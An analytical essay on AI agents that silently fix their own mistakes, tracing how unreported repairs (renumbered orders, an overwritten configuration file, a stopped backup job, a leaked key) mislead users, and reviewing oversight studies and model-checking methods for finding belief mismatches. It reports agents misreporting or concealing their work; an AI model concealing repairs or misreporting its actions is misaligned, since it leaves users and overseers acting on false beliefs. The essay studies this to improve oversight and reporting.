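This is why extra care wouldn't have helped him. If the form had required him to confirm each number, he would have confirmed it. A colleague comparing the form with the spreadsheet would have found that all six numbers matched. These precautions compare what a person did with what the person meant to do, so they catch slips but not a false belief that matches an error in the spreadsheet.

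The manager could have prevented the wrong refunds by making a new export on Wednesday. Exports also go out of date for ordinary reasons, such as when a customer cancels, so he is partly to blame. But companies number their orders so that people can refer to them later, and nobody checks before every use whether a number still belongs to the same order.

Reason also distinguished errors that do harm at once from latent errors, which do no harm until someone else's action or a local fault triggers them. He was thinking mainly of decisions that designers and managers make long before an accident. The agent's renumbering was also a latent error, although it stayed latent for less than a day. An investigator who starts with the last person to act will find the manager, and may not trace the error back to the renumbering.

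### Four kinds of later error

The refunds are a harmful action, the most obvious of four kinds of error that can follow from a silent repair. The manager has paid 90 dollars to the wrong people and has to ask for it back. Harmful actions tend to be discovered because they hurt someone, but discovery may take a while. Ben might assume the money is a discount and never mention it.

A false belief can also keep someone from taking a needed action. All 40 customers have confirmation emails with numbers that now belong to other people's orders. If the manager knew, he would write to them. Or suppose the agent had accidentally committed the payment provider's secret key to the company's shared code repository, then removed it in the next commit. Git keeps the earlier commit, so anyone with access to the repository can still read the key. The company needs to replace it, but nobody there knows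 this because the agent didn't report its mistake.

This kind of error is harder to find than a harmful action, because nothing happens when a person fails to replace a key. If a thief uses the key in the spring, the payment records will show the theft, but not that someone should have replaced the key the previous autumn.

The third kind of error is a wrong diagnosis when a symptom appears. A week later, Ana writes that her refund hasn't come. The manager looks up 5,203 in the form's history, sees that the refund went out, and tells her her bank must be slow. When two more customers complain, he opens the orders table and finds Ana under 5,238. He concludes that he must have scrambled his spreadsheet by sorting one column without the others. This is a common accident, and it explains everything he can see. He repays the six customers and deletes the spreadsheet, which was one of the few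 remaining records of the original numbers.

*The Observability Gap* (Wang and Wang, 2026) describes a similar difficulty in programming. In the experiment, a coding agent built a library of functions from scratch, guided only by human feedback on the visual output. Many different states of the code could produce the same output, so comments on the symptoms didn't reliably identify the causes, and the agent kept moving from one failure to another. When the researchers added a small amount of knowledge about the code, the work began to converge. Wang and Wang take this as strong evidence that the main obstacle was the limit on what people giving feedback could see, rather than the agent's programming skill.

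The experiment supports the comparison only indirectly, because it was about guiding an agent's current work rather than explaining a past event. The sales manager is in one respect worse off than the people giving feedback, because they knew the agent's code was at fault and he has no reason to suspect the agent.

The fourth kind is a false statement to colleagues. On Wednesday afternoon, the manager tells the accountant and the support team that the six customers have their money back. The accountant closes the matter. When Ana calls, a support worker assures her that the company has repaid her. They all believe what they say, and the manager's colleagues trust him because he issued the refunds himself. They have never seen the agent's report and may not know that an agent worked on the table.

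A false statement can therefore spread an agent's error to people who never used the agent. Wang and colleagues found that some incidents involving highly autonomous agents harmed such people. In one, Amazon's agent Kiro took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about thirteen hours. The people who lost service at least knew that something was wrong, whereas the support worker doesn't. Even if the manager later discovers the truth, he has to remember whom he told before he can correct them.

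One error can lead to another, as when the web shop's developer blamed the payment provider and then moved to a new one.

### Whether people notice what an agent has changed

The manager's refunds went wrong because he didn't notice the change in time. No controlled study seems to have tested how often people notice an agent's unreported repair. The nearest evidence comes from research on how people oversee agents, but the errors in that research were in the agent's current work.

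A person who watched the agent delete the orders table would probably stop it, but people don't always watch. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, studied 17 developers who used software agents. They handed over fairly small tasks, which made real-time monitoring optional and later review easier. Twelve of them worked at the same technology company, and people elsewhere may work differently. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners said they skipped or gave up on the reasoning an agent displayed because it took too much time or there was too much of it. One said that following an agent too closely turned them from a user of AI into "more of a maintainer of AI".

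Even people who watch an agent work can miss some of its actions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants supervised agents on websites with manipulative designs. The screen showed the agent's written plan beside its live actions, and eight participants said they switched between the two and often missed actions because the page changed so fast.

In the same study, however, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks when they supervised the agent. They often stopped it as soon as it did something they didn't expect, sometimes without identifying the trick. People can evidently prevent harm without understanding exactly what is wrong, if they are watching when the agent does something unexpected.

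A person who comes back to finished work has to find the problem in the result or in the record. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, which uses a web browser and displays a list of its steps with screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a young visitor and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them got the correct answer. The web shop's agent similarly filled in a waiting time of 30 seconds.

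Another participant, who was ordering food, read in the agent's log that three items had gone into the shopping cart and believed it, although the cart on the website held only two. This participant could have found the discrepancy by looking at the cart, whereas the sales manager would have needed to compare two lists of orders.

Many of the participants concentrated on the final result, or looked further only when something in it seemed unlikely. That is a sensible way to save time, and it works for errors that produce strange results. But a user who checks this way wouldn't look further at a table with the expected number of orders.

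The second study tried three ways of summarising the agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognised that it was wrong in 39% of cases with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and in 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each design was tested on different tasks, which may explain some of the difference. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A summary of the sales manager's session would look reasonable too, because a careful programmer would also add a column and then count the rows.

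For the third study, the researchers built a new display around the requirements and assumptions and compared it with the original. Participants judged 77% of answers correctly with the new display and 73% with the old one, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. The new display relied on the agent's account, so it showed a requirement as met whenever the agent wrongly claimed to have met it.

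### The nearest controlled experiment

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest thing to a test of silent repairs. The researchers gave 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills six short tasks each, to complete with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent wrote correct code. In another two, its code had an obvious defect and failed the automatic checks. In the remaining two, its code had a silent defect and passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

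Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed it, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the automatic checks, such as reading the code or trying an example of their own. But much of this effort couldn't have exposed the defect. In one task, the program had to keep a running total of a member's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the example supplied with the task might not have exposed this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the total wouldn't have been zero.

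In five of the 35 cases where participants produced evidence of the defect, they didn't recognise what it meant. They had the necessary information in front of them, as did the pilots who looked at the wrong mode code and did nothing.

The experiment also suggests why hiding an error is harmful in itself. When a silent defect immediately followed a task with an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in only 1 of 11. The second group contained just six people, so the result is tentative. If it holds up, a visible failure makes people more careful for a short time, and an agent that silently repairs its error removes that prompt just when its work deserves a closer look.

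The figure of 28 cases out of 71 can't be used to estimate how often users would discover a silent repair. In most respects the participants had an easier job than the sales manager. They had a written list of requirements, they knew they were supposed to evaluate the code, and the defect was in the function they had just requested. The manager had asked for a column of gift messages and would have had to look for a change in order numbers.

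In other respects the participants may have done worse than people at work would. One said the tasks felt low-stakes, so they had put in less effort. The results also varied with the defect, from 8% fixed in one task to 75% in another. A silent repair that changed something the user looks at every day might be easy to notice.

Records of ordinary use can't fill this gap. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* identified 16,118 episodes in which a developer and an agent were at odds, and in 22.58% of them the agent had misreported its own work. Only 9.33% of all the episodes reached a visible resolution, and 91.49% of those resolutions needed an explicit correction from the developer, so once a dispute had begun, much depended on the user. But the study counts only problems that a developer objected to. It leaves out errors that agents repaired before anyone complained, so it can't show how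 often agents fix their errors without a user noticing first.

### A simulated supervisor

If people don't notice a change themselves, it matters whether being told about it would alter what they do. Xu and colleagues tested this with a language model as the supervisor. In 284 cases from 72 coding tasks, the model wrote an agent's next instruction under three conditions: with the agent's reports alone, with the reports plus a fact they had failed to convey, or with the reports plus a fact already available from them.

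The instruction differed from the one based on the reports alone in 71.8% of cases when the model received the missing fact, and in 52.5% when it received the known one. The difference between the two conditions, averaged across tasks, was 18.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 10.2 to 28.0).

The known fact is a control for the effect of reading an extra sentence. It also shows that the measure is noisy, since a fact that added nothing new still changed more than half of the instructions. The model wrote only one instruction in each condition, so the experiment can't show how much its instructions would vary if it answered the same prompt twice.

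A changed instruction isn't necessarily better, either. The researchers inspected seven of the instructions written with knowledge of the missing fact, and only one explicitly addressed it. They also had agents continue from 14 pairs of instructions, each with one informed and one uninformed instruction. The informed instruction led to better behaviour in four pairs and the uninformed one in none. The other ten pairs showed no measurable difference. Many of the coding tasks were already solved by then, which left little room for improvement.

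The result is even weaker evidence about people, because a busy manager may skim the report or forget it, whereas a language model processes every sentence it receives. The facts also weren't limited to errors the agent had repaired.

But a person might also respond more strongly than the model did. If the agent reported that it had restored the table and re-created 40 orders, this would mean little to a reader who had only the agent's reports. The sales manager, however, knows that he exported a list at noon and is about to use it, so he would stop and compare the numbers.

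## Finding mismatches in advance by comparing two state machines

The captains, developers and managers in the earlier examples learned of mismatches by encountering them, but a designer can sometimes find one in advance. In *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, Rushby (2002) writes one description of what a system does and another of what its operator thinks it does, then has a computer search for events after which the two disagree.

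Both descriptions are *finite state machines*, which list the states something can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. Rushby runs the two machines side by side on the same events. A *model checker*, a program that tries the events in every possible order, visits every combination of states that the pair can reach. If the two states in a combination don't match, the program prints the events that led there.

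A test pilot in a simulator behaves more like an airline pilot than a state machine does, but can fly only a small share of the possible sequences. Rushby argues from experience in hardware design that a complete search of a simplified model usually finds more problems than partial testing of the real system. He recommends the method as a supplement to simulator tests for finding errors. A search that finds none doesn't prove that the real system has none.

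### The climb through 5,000 feet

Rushby's example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. One crew had permission to climb from 2,100 to 5,000 feet. The captain set the new altitude, which armed *altitude capture*, the function that ends a climb at the selected altitude. Shortly after the aircraft passed 4,000 feet, the autopilot switched by itself to a mode that levels the aircraft off smoothly at the selected altitude. It also disarmed altitude capture, because the new mode had taken over that function.

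A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the dial for the rate of climb. This took the autopilot out of the levelling-off mode, and with capture disarmed, nothing was left to end the climb. "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm," he said as the aircraft passed its altitude. He intervened, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet. He was wrong about the cause, because capture had armed and then disarmed itself, and the only sign of this in the cockpit was that a small window on the mode display had gone blank.

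Rushby describes the autopilot with two variables. P is the mode that controls the climb (vertical speed, airspeed, levelling off or altitude hold). C is true when altitude capture is armed. The pilot's mental model has a single variable, M, which is true when the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude. In this model, capture stays armed until the aircraft reaches that altitude or the pilot turns capture off.

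Six events can occur. The pilot can select vertical speed, airspeed or altitude hold, or press the capture button, and the aircraft can come near the selected altitude or reach it. The two machines agree as long as

M = (C or P = levelling off)

In words, the pilot expects the aircraft to stop at the selected altitude exactly when the autopilot is set to stop it there. The checker found a violation in 0.24 seconds:

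| Event | Mode (P) | Capture armed (C) | Pilot expects capture (M) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Vertical speed | No | No | Yes |
| The pilot presses the capture button | Vertical speed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The aircraft comes near the altitude | Levelling off | No | Yes | Yes |
| The pilot selects vertical speed | Vertical speed | No | Yes | No |

The automatic change in the third step causes no disagreement on its own, because the aircraft will still stop at 5,000 feet, but it means the pilot's next action will have an effect the pilot doesn't expect.

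Nancy Leveson and Everett Palmer had already analysed this incident by hand and proposed a fix, which keeps capture armed until the autopilot is holding the altitude. When Rushby added the fix to his description, the checker found a new mismatch. If the pilot armed capture and then selected altitude hold, the revised autopilot would disarm capture, while the pilot's model still had it armed. Rushby undid that part of the fix, and the checker found another mismatch. A pilot who pressed the capture button again during levelling off would expect this to cancel the capture, but the aircraft would level off anyway. He then made the autopilot ignore the button in that mode, and the checker found no more mismatches. The final design could reach only seven of the 16 combinations of P, C and M, and the two machines agreed in all seven.

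Rushby knew about the original mismatch before he started, so finding it was a weak test of the method. The mismatch in the proposed fix is better evidence, because Leveson and Palmer hadn't reported it, although they had warned that their fix might conflict with other goals. However, the example is tiny, and Rushby says he doesn't know whether his description matches the real autopilot.

### Which differences matter

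The pilot's model leaves out the levelling-off mode, which does no harm for most of the climb. A mental model should leave out details that the operator doesn't need, so a useful comparison has to separate harmless simplifications from dangerous ones. Rushby's formula does this by comparing only what each machine implies about the end of the climb.

*Do You Know What Mode You're In?* (Andre and Degani, 1997) approaches the question through what the operator can see. One rainy night, Degani set his car's cruise control to 40 miles an hour. When traffic sped up, he pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles. By the time he left the highway, he had forgotten about the cruise control. He took his foot off the pedal, expecting to coast up to an intersection. When his speed fell just below 40, the cruise control took over again, and he lost control of the car as it sped into the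 empty intersection.

Their state machine for the car has five levels, from fully manual to fully automatic. In one level, the cruise control is on but has no speed to hold. In another, it is holding a speed in reserve while the driver overrides it with the pedal. The switches look the same in both. If the driver releases the pedal, the car slows down in the first level, while in the second the automatic control eventually starts. Even a driver who understands the system perfectly can't predict which will happen without remembering what he did earlier.

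In later work with Michael Heymann, Degani made the operator's task part of the comparison. The analyst groups the machine's states so that the operator needs to know only which group the machine is in to do the task safely. A person who relies on nightly backups, for example, doesn't need to know which program makes them, but does need to know whether new copies are still arriving.

### A backup job that an agent forgot to restart

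This invented example is small enough to check by hand. A backup job on an office computer copies the firm's project files to a second disk every night. The office manager asks an agent to tidy the project folders. The agent moves one folder to the wrong place, notices, and stops the backup job so that it won't copy the misplaced folder. The agent then puts the folder back, forgets to restart the job, and reports that the folders are tidy.

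From time to time, the manager deletes all copies more than a week old to free up space. She does this only when she believes the job is on. The job can be on or off, and she can believe either, which gives four combinations:

| Backup job | Her belief | How it comes about | Deleting the old copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | This is the starting state | Safe, because a week of copies remains and more will follow |
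| Off | Off | She stops the job herself | She keeps them, because she knows no more are coming |
| Off | On | The agent stops the job without telling her | Harmful, because no new copies are replacing them |
| On | Off | None of these events leads here | She would keep copies she doesn't need |

When the manager starts or stops the job, both the job's state and her belief about it change, but when the agent stops it, only the job's state changes. The checker would test whether the job is on whenever she deletes old copies. It would report a violation if the agent stops the job and the manager then deletes the copies. If the job has been off for three weeks, every copy is more than a week old, so she deletes them all.

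The model has no clock, so the checker would also report a violation if she deleted old copies an hour after the agent stopped the job, even though a week of copies would remain. Rushby accepts such false alarms. A loose model allows more sequences of events than can really happen, so if the checker finds no error in it, a more exact model won't contain one either. An analyst needs to add detail only when false alarms interfere with the analysis.

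Now suppose the agent tells the manager as it stops the job, and she understands. The agent's event then changes both the job and her belief from on to off. Only the first two combinations in the table remain reachable, so the harmful deletion can't occur. If the agent mentions the stopped job only in its closing report, the notice becomes a separate event, and she could still delete the copies before reading it.

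To model a missed notice, the analyst adds a second version of the agent's event, in which the job stops but the user's belief doesn't change. This makes the combination "off, believed on" reachable again, along with the harmful deletion. The checker shows only what can happen, not how often, so it would report the same violation whether the user missed half of all notices or one in a thousand. Judging how much a notice helps would require probabilities.

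Rushby tested something similar by modelling a forgetful pilot. He added an event called "whoops" that could flip the pilot's belief about altitude capture at any moment, and the checker found many errors. He then added a light that shows whether capture is armed, and had the pilot reset her belief from the light before every action. Her belief could still be wrong between actions but never straight after one, which Rushby considered good enough. Checking the job's status before every deletion would protect the office manager in the same way, even if she had missed the notice.

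This result assumes that a person who looks at a display also understands it. The eye-tracking study of Boeing 747 pilots gives reason to doubt that assumption. Rushby acknowledges that his method covers only a small part of human thinking and does not account for excessive demands on attention.

### Guessing what the user believes

An analyst can't directly extract a person's mental model and enter it into a model checker. Rushby says he needs only a plausible model, not any particular pilot's, and an analyst can take one from training materials. Users of AI agents seldom have a common training course, but for beliefs about a system's state, an analyst can assume that the user believes whatever she last set, saw or was told. The backup example uses this assumption, which describes most stale beliefs well.

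Another approach is to work out what the user is in a position to know. Moses and Shamo (2013), in *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems*, apply a formal logic of knowledge to people who supervise automation. In this kind of logic, a person knows something only if it is true in every state that fits what she has observed. If the office manager has seen only the agent's report, both "on" and "off" fit her observations, so an analyst can establish that she doesn't know the job is on without guessing what she believes.

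*Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026) describes a related method from AI planning called *model reconciliation*, in which the agent compares its own model with the human's and sends the fewest updates needed to bring the human's model closer to its own. The office manager would need only one update, that the backup job is off. *The Mirror Agent Model* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) adds a way to score such messages by how much they reduce or increase the divergence between the probabilities in the agent's model and those in the observer's.

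This kind of reconciliation requires knowing the human's model. The robot is usually assumed to know it, an assumption that *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls unrealistic. The paper instead uses a language model to predict how the human's model differs from the robot's, with the help of the user's question. After a silent repair, the user has no reason to ask a question. *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) notes that researchers mainly measure what people believe about a situation by pausing the task to question them or by surveying them afterwards. It favours inferring beliefs by observing people, which would be difficult when the user has left the agent to work alone.

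In *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026) reject modeling the recipient's beliefs for handovers between workers. The next worker may not have been chosen when the report is written, so they regard any model of that person's beliefs as an "unverifiable estimate". Their software instead compares a system's log with the outgoing worker's report and marks each fact as confirmed by both, found in only one, or in conflict. In 13 cases from a simulated task, reports built this way contained more useful information, by the researchers' estimate, than the worker's report or the log alone. They also contained much less misinformation than reports a language model wrote directly from the same material. The study did not have recipients continue the task using the reports.

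The same comparison could work on an agent's report and its execution log. It would flag the stopped backup job, which appears only in the log. But it would also flag most of the agent's routine actions, so someone would still have to decide which differences the user needs to hear about.

### Actions nobody listed

An agent that can run any command has no complete list of actions like the six events Rushby used to describe everything his autopilot does. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safety rules for agents' plans. It reports that existing verified systems handle between 5 and 30 actions. The median session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data contained 59 actions. One tool in the review checks workflows of up to 5,000 steps and components in under a second, but it requires developers to lay out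 the whole workflow in advance, and most agents choose their next step as they go.

An analyst can partly avoid this problem by describing effects instead of actions. In the backup example, the single event "the agent stops the job without telling the user" covers any reason the agent had and any command it used. The analyst could add one such event for every setting the agent can change. The checker would then find a possible mismatch in every setting, as expected, but it would also show which of the user's actions turn a mismatch into harm. The user should check the current state before taking those actions.

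The number of combinations grows quickly, though. Each on/off setting has four combinations of state and belief, so twelve independent settings have about 17 million. In 2002, Rushby described searches of tens of millions of states as routine, and other techniques can often handle far more. Sixty settings, one for each line that the web shop's agent rewrote, would have more than 10³⁶ combinations even if each line could only be on or off.

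Having a language model write the formal description would save work but could introduce errors. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark in which GPT-4o, a model from 2024, translated planning problems into a formal language. Its translations were in the correct form 96.1% of the time, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. Newer models may do better. A checker that works from a wrong description can give false assurance by reporting no errors.

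Most of the work in the review concerns whether an agent's plan obeys a rule, not whether the user's beliefs are true. *VeriPlan* (2025), for instance, uses a model checker to test a language model's plans against rules the user has set. Participants found its feedback useful, but a plan can obey every rule and still leave the user with a false belief. No published study seems to have applied Rushby's comparison to an AI agent and its user.

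### Variables nobody included

A model checker can find a mismatch only in the variables included in the model. Suppose the agent had stopped the backup job on Monday afternoon and restarted it on Thursday morning. The job is on and the manager believes it is on, so the checker finds no mismatch. But three nights of copies are missing, and she will find out only if she needs a file as it was on Tuesday. To catch the problem, the analyst would need to add a variable for whether every night has a copy.

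Analysts choose variables by thinking about what could go wrong, so they are most likely to leave out changes nobody expects. The web shop's developer had asked for a new mail server. An analyst modelling that task would probably have included the mail settings and perhaps the database connection, but would have had little reason to include how long the shop waits for its payment provider.

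## What brings the user's picture up to date

An analyst can't list in advance every setting an agent might change, so some users will have to learn of a repair after it has happened. For a user to do so, a record of the repair has to exist, a notice has to reach her, and her belief has to change. A record can exist without any notice, and a user can receive a notice and keep her old belief, but people who call an agent's work transparent often fail to distinguish these steps.

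In the web shop case, there was only a record of the repair, in the agent's log. If the agent had written in its closing message that it had rebuilt the configuration file, the developer would also have had a notice. Her belief about the waiting time would still have been out of date if she had skimmed the message or read it without thinking of payments. The pilots who looked at the wrong mode code and did nothing were in much the same position.

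An engineer can check for a record by opening the log, and for a notice by reading what the user received. To find out whether the user's belief has changed, someone has to ask her or watch what she does next. Most experiments on agents' reports check whether the user received a notice, but not whether her belief changed.

### Whether the user could have read the log

A critic might say that the developer is herself to blame, because the log was on her computer. Xu and colleagues provide some evidence of what she would have learned from reading it, because their model also answered the questions from other parts of the record, including the terminal scrollback, the text a user sees when scrolling back through the session.

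| What the model read | Average length in characters | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The latest report | 2,565 | 23.9% |
| All reports | 6,564 | 52.0% |
| Reports, running commentary and command headers | 13,065 | 63.9% |
| Terminal scrollback | 25,477 | 73.6% |
| Full record without the agent's reasoning | 107,388 | 89.0% |
| Full record | 167,389 | 92.7% |

The critic is right that the information exists, but the scrollback, the part a user can most easily reach, closed only about half of the gap between the reports and the full record. The terminal shortens or collapses long outputs. A quick look at the end of the log would help even less, since adding the last two tool calls to the reports raised the score by only half a point.

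A real user would probably learn less than these scores suggest. The model read every character, and the full record without the reasoning is about 18,000 words, which would take a person more than an hour to read. The model could also learn from the researchers' questions. If they asked why an attempt had failed, it knew that one had. The developer would have opened the log with no question in mind, looking for anything odd among dozens of ordinary actions.

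The report also gives the user little reason to open the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich had a model reconstruct the types of action in a session from the report alone, and it recovered roughly a fifth of the log. The log becomes useful once she suspects a repair, and software can search it for her at any time.

### Mentioning a repair and explaining it

One remedy would be to have agents mention every repair. Xu and colleagues tested something close to this with 99 facts that, in the judgment of two people, a report had mentioned in too little detail. Three models answered a question about each fact under three conditions: with the original report, with a further mention of the subject added, or with a passage of evidence from the record added.

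The extra mention made no detectable difference to scores, which changed by −0.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 2.5). The models scored 18.9 points higher with the evidence than with the mention (13.7 to 24.1).

Part of this result comes from how the researchers built the additions. They chose the evidence knowing the right answer, and some passages contained it almost word for word. Without the eleven passages that overlapped most with the answer, the gain falls to 13.8 points. In the quarter of cases with the least overlap, it is 2.8 points, which could be chance. The mentions were not meant to contain the answer. So the experiment mostly shows that readers can answer a question when the text contains the answer, but not when it only names the topic.

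That is still a useful warning about lines such as "tidied up the configuration", which only name a topic. But if the developer read "rebuilt the configuration file", she could open the file and look, which the models couldn't do. A bare mention may therefore help people more than it helped the models, as long as they remember enough to recognise what is wrong.

Agents may also be able to convey more without writing more. Xu and colleagues compared original reports with rewrites of equal length at 129 points in the work, and readers scored 67.2% with the originals and 75.5% with the rewrites. A second set of rewrites, which concentrated on the kinds of fact that reports tend to lose, scored about the same as the first (75.7%). However, the model that wrote both sets had the full record, so the result doesn't show that an agent would use the space this well when reporting on its own work.

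The instruction made more difference when Xu and colleagues kept the original reports and added a summary. Without a summary, readers recovered 1.7% of the facts they couldn't have inferred from the reports. They recovered 3.1% when the summary followed a plain request to describe current progress, 28.1% with a fixed structure, and 60.2% when the request named four categories to cover: failures, facts, progress and the state of the environment.

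The summaries organised by category were also more than three times as long as the plain ones. When they were about the same length, they recovered only 11.0%, which was still an improvement. An agent that has to report failures by name will probably report more of them, but its summary has to be long enough to fit them.

### What a repair notice has to contain

A notice has to correct the false beliefs that a silent repair leaves behind. The user believes that nobody touched the file, so she needs to know what changed and when. She also needs to know which parts were restored, or she may distrust the whole file and redo work that is fine, and which parts were not, because she will otherwise be mistaken about them.

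The agent should then say what it couldn't check, because a user who reads "all tests pass" may assume that the tests cover everything. Finally, it should tell the user what to do or avoid. A user told that the agent restored a table from a snapshot may not realize that the restore made her exported list of order numbers unsafe to use.

For the web shop, a notice could read:

> Please check the payment waiting time in the shop's configuration file. I guessed the current value of 30 seconds and don't know what it was before. At 14:05, while adding the mail server, I overwrote the whole file and lost the other 60 lines. I found no saved copy. By 14:09 I had rewritten them, 52 from text I had read earlier in the session and eight from common defaults, which I marked with the comment "guessed". Your comments are missing. The shop starts and reaches its database, but I haven't tested slow payments,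 and I can't tell whether customers saw errors between 14:05 and 14:09. Please keep any old backups of this machine until you have compared the eight lines with them.

The notice starts with the request because the user may stop reading after two sentences. The times let her explain an error page that a customer saw that afternoon. The agent can't include the old waiting time because it no longer has it, but seeing the number 30 will probably remind her that she once changed the waiting time to 120.

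Some repairs can be reported in one sentence. In the pytest task, the agent took its fix out of two files and then copied it back. It could have written: "During a comparison I briefly removed the fix from two files, then restored both from backups and confirmed that they match." If the agent hadn't compared the files with the backups, it would have to leave out "and confirmed that they match", and the user would know that nobody had checked.

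### Why a correction may not replace the old belief

Even after a clear notice, the user may keep reasoning from the old belief. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), the psychologists Johnson and Seifert had people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said that a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the fire. They did so less when the correction also supplied evidence of another cause, arson.

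*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation in memory* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang, 2010) reports that the effect also weakened, but didn't disappear, when people received a specific warning about it beforehand.

These readers had to give up an explanation they had just formed about a stranger's fire, while the developer has to replace a number that she chose herself and that used to be right. She may find this easier, since people are used to settings changing, or harder, since she has relied on the number for longer. The experiments don't show which, but they do suggest that a notice should give the new state as well as report that the old one has gone. If she reads only "The waiting time has changed", she has no new number and will fall back on 120.

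### Where and when the notice appears

An agent can send a message at once, wait for its final report, or leave a mark on the thing it changed.

| | Whom it reaches | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate message | The user, before she acts on the old belief | She is busy and dismisses it, or gets too many |
| Final report | The user, at a natural break in her work | She acts before the report arrives, or a colleague acts without seeing it |
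| Mark on the changed object | Anyone who opens the object, however much later | Nobody opens it, or it can't hold a mark |

Research on cockpits supports signals that don't depend on the user looking in the right place. In *Good Vibrations* (1999), Sklar and Sarter compared ways of alerting pilots in a simulator to mode changes they hadn't commanded. Some pilots got only the usual visual signal, some got a vibration on the wrist, and others got both. Pilots who got the vibration noticed more of the changes and responded faster, and the vibration didn't disrupt their other visual tasks.

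A vibration can direct attention to a change but can't explain it. The same is true of a sound or phone alert from an agent, so the alert needs to come with a message the user can understand. The pilots were also in their seats and working, whereas a user who has left an agent running overnight may be asleep when the alert arrives.

Waiting until the final report to mention a repair is risky, because what an agent leaves out early tends to stay out. In Xu and colleagues' tasks, a reader of the reports was missing about 22 facts per task by the last of the four stages, and about 19 of those dated from earlier stages. An agent that notes each repair as it happens and copies the notes into its report would be less likely to leave repairs out.

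The idea of marking changed objects comes from research on shared documents. In *A framework for asynchronous change awareness in collaborative documents and workspaces*, Tam and Greenberg (2006) write that people keeping track of changes made while they were away need to know who made each change, what it was, and where, when, how and why it happened. They add that people may start by asking what happened to a particular document, what a particular colleague has been doing, or what has changed across the whole workspace.

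The final report suits someone who wants to know what the agent has been doing. The support worker in the furniture company has never seen the report and starts from Ana's order. A line on the order's page, "An agent renumbered this order on Tuesday; it was 5,203", would give the worker this information when she needs it, and nobody would have to remember a notice from the week before.

But a mark helps only if somebody opens the object. When the payments failed, the web shop's developer reasoned from memory without opening the file, so the comment "guessed" would not have helped her that evening. Some objects can't hold a comment. JSON files, for instance, don't allow them, and adding one can break the program that reads the file. A mark is also one more change to someone else's work. For a serious repair, then, the agent should both leave a mark and send a message.

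### When a repair is worth an interruption

Most successful runs include a corrected error, so an agent that sent a message about each one would interrupt its user constantly, and she would soon stop reading. A simple rule can separate the repairs that can't wait. The agent should notify the user at once when

*p × L > C*

*p* is the chance that the user acts on the outdated belief before the final report reaches her. *L* is the added loss if she does, compared with if she had known. *C* is the loss from interrupting her, including the time she needs to get back to her work.

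Suppose an interruption costs five minutes of a person's time, or about 5 dollars. The other figures below are invented too.

| Repair | *p* | *L* | *p × L* | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A misspelled heading, corrected in a new file | 0.001 | $5 | $0.005 | Don't interrupt |
| 40 renumbered orders, with two hours of work still to do | 0.25 | $200 | $50 | Notify at once |
| A guessed waiting time, 20 minutes before the report | 0.0001 | $3,000 | $0.30 | Wait for the report |

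For the orders, *p* is high because support staff use order numbers all afternoon, and *L* covers a wrong refund and the work of correcting it. The heading is too trivial to mention.

The developer is very unlikely to meet a slow payment provider in the next 20 minutes, so the agent doesn't need to interrupt her about the waiting time. But the wrong number will stay in the file after that. If it has a 20% chance of misleading her within a year, the expected loss is 600 dollars, while reading a few sentences in the report costs her well under a dollar. So the agent should apply the rule twice. It first decides whether to interrupt, counting only the time until the report. It then decides whether to include the repair in the report, counting the whole time the change may last and using the cost of reading as *C*.

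The rule assumes that every notice changes the user's belief. If only half of them do, the expected benefit is half of *p × L*. That share is likely to fall as the number of notices grows, so each unnecessary notice makes the next important one less effective. The designers of the bank warning in the Comair aircraft faced the same trade-off.

Nobody knows all three terms. The agent has the most information about what it changed, but it has no access to the spreadsheet the sales manager exported at noon or to his plan to issue refunds the next day. The user knows her own plans but doesn't know that anything has happened. The company can estimate in advance what a wrong payment or a lost backup would cost, and how much an interruption disrupts its staff's work.

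The company should therefore set *L* and *C* for each kind of object, and require immediate notice for some of them, such as payments, permissions and backups. The agent then has to estimate only *p*, preferably after asking at the start of the task who else uses the data. It shouldn't estimate *L* without the company's help, because an agent that believes 30 seconds is the normal waiting time will put the loss at zero. When the agent can't verify a value, it should assume the value is wrong.

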